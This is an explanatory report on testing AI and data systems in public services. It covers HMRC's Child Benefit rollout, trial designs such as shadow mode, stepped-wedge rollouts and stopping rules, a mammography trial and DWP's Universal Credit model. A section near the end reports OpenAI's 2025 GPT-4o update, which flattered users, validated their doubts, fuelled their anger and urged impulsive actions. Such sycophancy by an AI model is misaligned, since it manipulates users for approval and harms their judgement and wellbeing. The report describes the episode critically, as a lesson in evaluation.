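| Letters and forms | A trial with a few hundred claimants |
| Eligibility law | A new random audit |
| Public knowledge of the rules | New paid attempts and another audit |

The amount of testing should match the size of the change. If correcting a spelling mistake in a letter required another three-month pilot, staff would have a strong reason to keep the correction off the list.

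HMRC settled its changes to the payroll check and the form two months before it received final approval for wider data sharing. According to the National Audit Office, the rules required HMRC to report variations during the pilot but not changes it made afterwards. The review board has since said it would expect to hear about major changes, and has introduced an annual check. That is an improvement, but a yearly check could easily have come too late, because HMRC opened most of its enquiries within six weeks.

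A list of intended changes would not have included the five-year travel window, because HMRC did not know about it. Catching such a change requires comparing the first rollout data with the pilot data. If the Home Office's file included travel dates, HMRC could have spotted the change immediately by checking the oldest one.

### Existing rules and guidelines

Britain requires pilots for sharing fraud data under the Digital Economy Act 2017. The *Code of practice for public authorities disclosing information* requires departments to agree in advance what would count as success or failure and to get a minister's approval before the pilot starts. By the time of the government's review of the Act, public bodies had run more than 100 data-sharing pilots, and the Cabinet Office claimed savings of at least £137 million, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government to retain data sharing powers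 in Digital Economy Act after review*. Most of that was fraud identified in Covid-19 loan schemes. The total does not show whether the pilots' results predicted results at larger scale.

HMRC followed this procedure, and its rollout still went wrong. HMRC's *Information Disclosure Guide* describes the purpose of such a pilot as exploring "the benefit of the data share", a much narrower aim than testing a national service. During the Child Benefit pilot, HMRC tracked suspected fraud, losses prevented and the share of cases it confirmed. None of these measures would have risen if an eligible family went without money for a month.

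Medicine has more detailed guidance in DECIDE-AI, a guideline from Vasey and colleagues for small live studies in which an AI system affects patients' care. It has 27 items, which 151 experts from 18 countries helped to choose. Researchers who follow it should report how they recruited and trained the staff, how often staff disagreed with the system and why, what errors occurred, and every change they made to the system during the study. HMRC made such a change when it dropped telephone interviews partway through its pilot because few claimants attended.

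DECIDE-AI sets standards for reporting a study, not for running it, so researchers who never measured how staff improved with practice can comply by saying so and explaining why. A comparison group is optional because small studies can rarely prove that a system works better than the alternative. An official could therefore read a study that meets every item and still not know whether the system is an improvement.

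There is little evidence yet on whether the DECIDE-AI guideline has changed anything. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) checked 19 studies of AI for this eye disease and found that they reported only 30.3% of the AI-specific items, compared with 84.7% of the general ones. None of the studies cited DECIDE-AI, but many were published before it came out in May 2022 or within months afterward, so the review shows that such a guideline was needed rather than that it failed.

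Legara and colleagues assess the institution rather than the AI system. Their framework covers approvals and daily work, data access, qualified people to act on the results, funding after the pilot ends, and legal authority. An institution may be ready for a limited pilot but not for a wider rollout. They present the framework as practical guidance that still needs testing outside the school system where it was developed.

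### Which designs have evidence behind them

| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Revealed the image fault in Toronto and the first Smart Check model's bias |
| Old process on a random share | Allowed Colorado to measure the effect of showing scores |
| Random audit | Standard statistics; DWP uses sampling to estimate overpayments |
| Pilot run by the eventual provider | Revealed that Kenya's ministry could not match the charity |
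| Paid attempts to beat the system | Revealed the standard rule's weakness in a Kenyan research study |
| Tests with the tool off | Used in medicine, with conflicting results on loss of skill |
| Deliberately wrong outputs | Used in medical experiments, with little evidence from public services |
| Deliberate choice of the hardest sites | Recommended; Opower shows only that easy sites can mislead |
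| Written list of changes | Recommended; HMRC shows only what can happen without one |

Revealing a fault is a modest standard for judging a pilot design, and nobody appears to have checked whether rollouts go better in departments that use these designs than in similar ones that don't. The designs with the least evidence are also among the cheapest, so a department has little to lose by trying a change list before anyone has proved its value.

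### When the model changes every few months

A supplier may replace its model long before a department finishes a year of shadow mode and a series of audits. Testing also delays improvements. If a new model would cut the error rate from 2% to 1% on a million decisions a year, a three-month delay would mean 2,500 more wrong decisions. If every update needed approval from the British review board, which takes around six weeks, four updates a year would mean 24 weeks of waiting.

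This is a serious objection to repeating the whole pilot for each model. But much of what a pilot tests stays the same when the model changes, including the letters, the appeals team and the offices with old records. HMRC's and Michigan's worst faults were in rules and procedures.

A department can also reuse the 1,825 audited claims to test a new model in an afternoon, provided it has kept the records as they first arrived, not as caseworkers later corrected them. It should withhold those claims from the supplier and replace some every year, or the supplier may tune the model to them.

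The department can then run both models on live claims, with the new one in shadow mode, and check only the claims on which they disagree. If the models disagree on 300 of 10,000 claims, and the new one is right on 180 of those and the old one on 120, the new model is very probably better. This takes 300 checks instead of 10,000. It doesn't reveal mistakes that both models make, so the department still needs regular random audits.

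Skipping shadow mode to save time would be risky. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to robots' AI components in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and then in shadow mode. Of the faults detected before the upgrades went live, 40% appeared only in shadow mode. The proportion may be quite different for benefit claims. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) recommends testing AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, on past cases, then in shadow mode, then on low-risk tasks and finally in a randomised comparison, with the pass marks set beforehand.

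*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found few direct studies of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use.

Some tests can't be shortened to fit the supplier's timetable, because staff take months to lose a skill and claimants take months to learn a rule. A department could keep one version for a year and skip those in between, though it would miss some improvements. If officials can easily reverse a benefit review, the quick tests may be enough to start with a small number of cases. For decisions about a child's safety, a department should use only a supplier that will keep each version available until the department has tested its replacement.

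## Staged rollouts with comparison groups and stopping rules

No test before launch can fully show how staff and claimants will behave, or how queues will change, once a system covers everyone. A department can still find out during the rollout, because it rarely switches every office over on the same day. If officials choose the first offices by lottery, the offices still waiting form a fair comparison group. Starting with the keenest or best-prepared offices makes the comparison less fair, because the later offices will differ from them, as Opower's later sites did.

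### Drawing lots between offices

In cluster randomisation, officials randomly assign whole offices, rather than individual claims, to the new system or the old one. Comparing whole offices also includes the people who fall behind when others move up a queue.

The design needs more cases because checks from the same office tend to have similar results, which statisticians account for with the design effect. If checks were independent, roughly 350 per process could detect a rise in precision from 30% to 40%. With 20 checks per office and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.05, the requirement rises to about 680 checks, or 35 offices, per process. In a trial with ten offices, one bad manager could decide the result. Officials can reduce that risk by pairing similar offices and tossing a coin to decide which office in each pair uses which process.

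### Joining in random order

In a stepped-wedge design, every office starts without the system, and the offices adopt it in random order until all have it. Suppose the system wrongly stops three extra payments per 1,000 claims, while a change in the law adds two more each quarter in every office. The table shows wrongly stopped payments per 1,000 claims, with bold marking the quarters when an office has the system.

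| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices that join in April | 10 | **15** | **17** | **19** |
| Offices that join in July | 10 | 12 | **17** | **19** |
| Offices that join in October | 10 | 12 | 14 | **19** |

Comparing offices within the same quarter shows that the system caused three extra mistakes (15 against 12, then 17 against 14). An official who compared January with December would wrongly blame it for nine.

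By October every office has the system, so slow effects are hard to measure. They can also mislead an analyst who assumes the effect is constant. Suppose the harm doubles to six mistakes in an office's second quarter, perhaps because staff have stopped reading files. The April offices then go from 15 mistakes to 20 between spring and summer, and the July offices go from 12 to 17. Both rise by five, so an analyst who uses the April offices as the comparison will conclude the system has no effect. The right comparison is with the October offices, which rise by only two.

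Each step also has to last long enough for results to arrive. HMRC opened the last enquiries of its first Child Benefit rollout in October 2025, but by the end of December it had completed only 10% of the cases it eventually confirmed as ineligible, according to the National Audit Office. If HMRC had expanded in monthly steps, it would have reached every office before it knew much about the results from the first.

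### Varying the share of people covered

A two-stage saturation design measures how people with a system affect people without it. Officials first randomly assign each area a share of claims to handle with the system, from none to all. They then randomly choose which claims in the area make up that share. Crépon and colleagues used this design to study job-search help in France.

Suppose a department tries software that speeds up claims, and measures the average number of days to a decision.

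| Share of claims with the software | Days with it | Days without it | Direct effect | Spillover on those without it | Effect on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30 | – | – | – |
| 25% | 20 | 32 | −12 | +2 | −1 |
| 75% | 24 | 36 | −12 | +6 | −3 |
| 100% | 26 | – | – | – | −4 |

Write *Y*₁(*s*) for the average wait with the software in areas where a share *s* of claims has it, and *Y*₀(*s*) for the wait without it in the same areas. The direct effect is *Y*₁(*s*) − *Y*₀(*s*). The spillover is *Y*₀(*s*) − *Y*₀(0), the extra wait for people without the software compared with areas where nobody has it. The effect on everyone is

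*s* × *Y*₁(*s*) + (1 − *s*) × *Y*₀(*s*) − *Y*₀(0).

An ordinary trial within any of the mixed areas would show a gain of 12 days, but the national gain is four days. A department needs some areas at 100% to find this out, because a queue that is manageable at three-quarters of the load may become unmanageable at full load.

The design needs many areas, and estimates of the spillover are often imprecise. It also works only if the areas are separate. If one national team handles every appeal, a flood of appeals from the fully covered areas will delay people in the areas with no software, and the comparison won't show the harm.

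### Keeping some offices without the system

A long-term holdout is a group that officials choose at random to stay without the system for years after everyone else has it. Officials need one to measure deskilling, gaming and feedback loops, because these effects grow slowly and a stepped-wedge rollout has no comparison group left by the time they begin to matter.

A holdout for measuring deskilling has to consist of whole offices. If a caseworker sees a score for nine claims in ten, her judgement of the tenth shows how well she now works without help, but not how well she would have worked if she had never used the system. To detect gaming, the holdout areas should use a different rule, so that claimants there gain nothing by learning the new one. If claims clustered unusually just past the new rule's threshold everywhere except in the holdout, that would be strong evidence that people are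 responding to the rule.

A holdout breaks a feedback loop only if engineers keep its data separate and its staff choose cases without the system's help. Even then, the department needs random audits, because the old process has its own biases.

Suppose a department with 400 offices holds out 20 and checks 200 claims in each. If 10% of claims are incorrect, the department can measure that rate to within about three percentage points. Checking four times as many claims in the same 20 offices barely improves the estimate. Holding out 40 offices narrows the margin of error to about two points, but the department then has to maintain the old software, and train new staff to use it, in twice as many offices.

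It is better to keep the same offices in the holdout until a fixed end date, and to end it early if there is good evidence that the system protects people from serious harm. Moving the holdout to different offices each year would spread the burden more fairly, but it would spoil the comparison, because an office that has used the system for a year has already lost some practice in working without it, and its claimants may already know the rule.

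### When to stop

HMRC's first rollout began slowly, but HMRC would have moved to the next stage whatever happened in the first seven weeks.

A stopping rule sets this out in advance. It specifies a measure, a threshold, a person with the power to stop the rollout, and what happens to the people already affected. HMRC could have based one on telephone calls, which it counted every week. These are some of the auditors' figures.

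| Week beginning | New enquiries | Calls as a share of open enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 10% |
| 8 September | 268 | 8% |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 4% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 16% |

If HMRC had agreed to pause the rollout when calls rose above 10% of open enquiries, it would have paused at the end of the week of 29 September. It would then have avoided suspending payments to about 14,000 families, more than 8,000 of whom were probably eligible. The August figure was just under 10%, so a 9% threshold would have paused the rollout that month, while a 15% threshold would not have helped.

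Picking 10% is easy with hindsight, but HMRC would have needed a call rate from the pilot to choose it beforehand. The call rate also makes a rollout look healthiest just as it speeds up. It halved in the week of 15 September, apparently because HMRC had just opened so many enquiries that many families had not yet had time to ring. Dividing calls by the enquiries opened two or three weeks earlier would help.

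Outcomes can also make a good scheme look bad. Eligible parents' cases closed first, so fewer than one in ten of the cases closed by the end of December were ineligible, and even a good scheme would have failed a rule based on that figure. Officials can avoid this by following everyone whose enquiry opened in the same week and waiting a fixed time, such as three months, before counting outcomes.

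#### False alarms

The more often evaluators look, the more likely they are to see a problem that isn't there. Suppose they compare offices with and without the system every week, and raise an alarm whenever the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the system makes no difference and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over ten weeks and about 93% over a year.

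If each comparison uses all the data so far and not just the latest week's, the results overlap and the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly, to about 19% after ten comparisons. Evaluators can bring it back to 5% by requiring significance at about the 1% level each time. But with a stricter threshold, they take longer to detect real harm.

The threshold for an alarm should depend on what the alarm triggers. HMRC had hoped to save £128 million in the first year, so an unnecessary week's pause would have postponed about £2.5 million of savings. But in the week of 20 October, its enquiries probably cut off about 3,000 eligible families. A department can reasonably set a loose threshold for a short pause and a strict one for abandoning the system or declaring it a success. Some events should trigger a pause without any statistics, such as the death of a child whose case the system had scored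 as safe.

At least one person with the power to stop a rollout should have no savings target to meet. HMRC had no senior responsible owner whose job it was to halt the scheme. Stopping new cases is only part of the remedy. When HMRC stopped opening enquiries, thousands of eligible families still had no payments, and many had to wait weeks longer. A better rule would have required HMRC to restore payments on the day it stopped opening enquiries.

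### HMRC's restart

HMRC was much more careful when it resumed in March 2026. It capped new enquiries at 50 a week, then raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April. Parents now had at least a month to reply before HMRC suspended anything, and they had to supply two kinds of evidence instead of four. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff rang or texted claimants to find out whether they understood the letters. HMRC called this period "hypercare" and planned to continue it until the end of June. A new working group led by a director would decide when to take on more cases.

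The cap of 50 letters a week limited the harm a mistake could do. If the share of eligible families were the same as in the first rollout, about 30 of them would get a letter each week. The slow start also let HMRC adjust its rules as evidence came in. It first left out all claimants in Northern Ireland, then brought back those who travelled to countries other than Ireland, because they broke the rules about as often as people in the rest of the UK.

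However, the cap did not give HMRC a comparison group. HMRC changed the travel data, the upfront checks, the forms, the evidence it asked for and the timing of suspensions all at once, so if the scheme now works better, nobody can say which change was responsible. HMRC is also unlikely to keep checking every case and making follow-up calls at several thousand enquiries a month, so the process it tested most closely will probably differ from the one it runs at scale.

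HMRC could have set up a comparison group cheaply. It could have taken 1,000 matched families, written to a randomly chosen half immediately and waited six months before writing to the rest. Some parents who move abroad eventually tell HMRC without a letter, so the scheme's estimated savings may include money HMRC would have saved anyway. The waiting group would have shown how many parents did this. If half the waiting families were ineligible and had one child each, the delay would have cost about £175,000 at £27.05 a week, and HMRC could have tried to recover some of it.

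HMRC doesn't appear to have published a threshold at which it would slow down. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, more than twice what the earlier caps would have allowed. It had closed only about 650 of them, so it was speeding up again before it knew how most would end.

### A hundred thousand mammograms

Swedish researchers did far more testing before recommending AI for breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial, run within the national screening programme, randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their scans read that way or with help from a commercial AI system. The system marked suspicious areas and scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

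Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results. Their main measure was interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This was a good choice because a missed cancer usually comes to light on its own, so the researchers could count what each method had missed without investigating healthy women. A benefits office cannot rely on this, because an overpayment that nobody checks may never be discovered.

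HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers against 93. The trial was designed to test whether AI was non-inferior, meaning no worse than the old method by more than a margin set in advance, and it was. AusDoc's headline goes further than the evidence, because the 12% drop could easily be chance. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

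AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and helped find 29% more cancers at screening without more false positives, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. epocrates reports that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher in the AI group than the 73.8% in the other group. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared.

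The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the researchers think the results could justify using AI in screening programmes, especially where there are too few radiologists. That seems fair, but the trial did not show that fewer women die, and some of the extra cancers may have been too slow-growing to do harm. It tested one way of using AI in one country. Because it assigned women rather than hospitals, it isn't designed to show whether radiologists who work with AI for years get worse at reading scans alone.

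### A good comparison of the wrong thing

A randomised comparison doesn't help if it measures the wrong outcome. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Before the launch, it ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, users liked the new version, and this persuaded OpenAI to go ahead even though some expert testers thought it seemed slightly "off".

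An update to GPT-4o reached ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, by OpenAI's count. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried too hard to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, such as whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up.

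A larger A/B test would only have made the result more misleading, because people did prefer the flattering answers when they read them. The testers had noticed the problem, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and seems to have had no rule that their doubts could stop a launch. HMRC's pilot had the same weakness, since none of its measures recorded harm to eligible families.

OpenAI could give everyone the old model back within days. A government agency can reinstall old software just as fast, but it can't so easily undo a debt notice or a lost home.

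### The Universal Credit test

In November 2026, DWP told MPs about a limited live test of an AI model that helps choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review. According to IBTimes UK, DWP says that staff make all the decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants. DWP doesn't appear to have published how many claims the test covers, how it chose them, whether there is a comparison group, or what result would end the test. A year earlier, the National Audit Office had counted four DWP models in development and testing, besides the one for advances.

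The programme is large enough to test the model against the existing way of choosing claims. Staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. In 2024–25 they found 20% of claims incorrect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22%, DWP would need to review about 6,500 claims chosen by the model and 6,500 chosen in the existing way. Together, these are about 1.1% of the number it had already reviewed. Reviewers should not know which method chose each claim.

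A higher success rate would not be enough to justify a rollout. The reviews had saved an average of about £500 each, so a model that finds many small errors could raise the success rate but lower the savings. DWP would also need to record how long the reviews take, how often people lose money because they could not produce a document in time, and whether this happens more to some groups than others. DWP would learn little about gaming or feedback loops from such a limited test, so it would have to keep a holdout after the rollout to study them.

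There are signs that DWP could do this well. It already reviews some claims at random, and the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (October 2026) found that the department pilots and refines new ideas before scaling them up, but should apply good practice more consistently.

### Is it fair to draw lots?

Any phased rollout means that two families with the same circumstances could face different checks because one lives near an office that joined early. People may reasonably object to a government deciding the order by chance, but officials usually choose it for their own convenience. In HMRC's first rollout, almost 24,000 families lost their payments at once, while about 14,000 others whom the travel data had also matched were still waiting when the rollout stopped. Any of them who later received a letter had a month to reply before losing anything. HMRC learned very little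 from that difference in treatment, whereas drawing lots for the order would at least have produced evidence.

A legal duty to treat like cases alike is a more serious obstacle, and how much it limits a trial depends on the country and the benefit. Officials should not decide at random what someone is entitled to. They are freer to vary the order in which they check claims, the wording of letters and whether caseworkers see a score. British law already accepts some unequal treatment for the sake of learning, since it requires departments to run a pilot before they share data to fight fraud. HMRC's pilot began with a random sample of claimants. A trial is hardest to defend when the system affects someone's safety and there is already good evidence about which option is better.

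A staged rollout also delays savings. In the stepped-wedge example, offices join an average of three months later than if they had all started in April. If the system would save £1 million a week nationally, the delay would cost about £13 million in lost savings. But if the department can train only a third of its staff each quarter, offices would have to wait anyway, and choosing their order by lot would add almost no cost. HMRC's first rollout was fast but saved less than half of what HMRC had hoped for in the first year.

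Political deadlines are probably the biggest practical obstacle to a staged rollout. DWP's savings target for Targeted Case Review grew from £2 billion by 2026–27 to £13.6 billion by March 2030. Couling, a DWP official, told MPs about pressure to develop AI for the reviews faster and said he was resisting those who wanted to "snatch at success", according to Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy*. A stepped-wedge rollout suits a deadline better than an open-ended pilot does, because officials can announce at the start when the last office will join. But a stopping rule may delay that date. If a minister has already promised the savings, officials will be reluctant to apply the rule, so they should get the minister to agree to the threshold for stopping before the first office joins.
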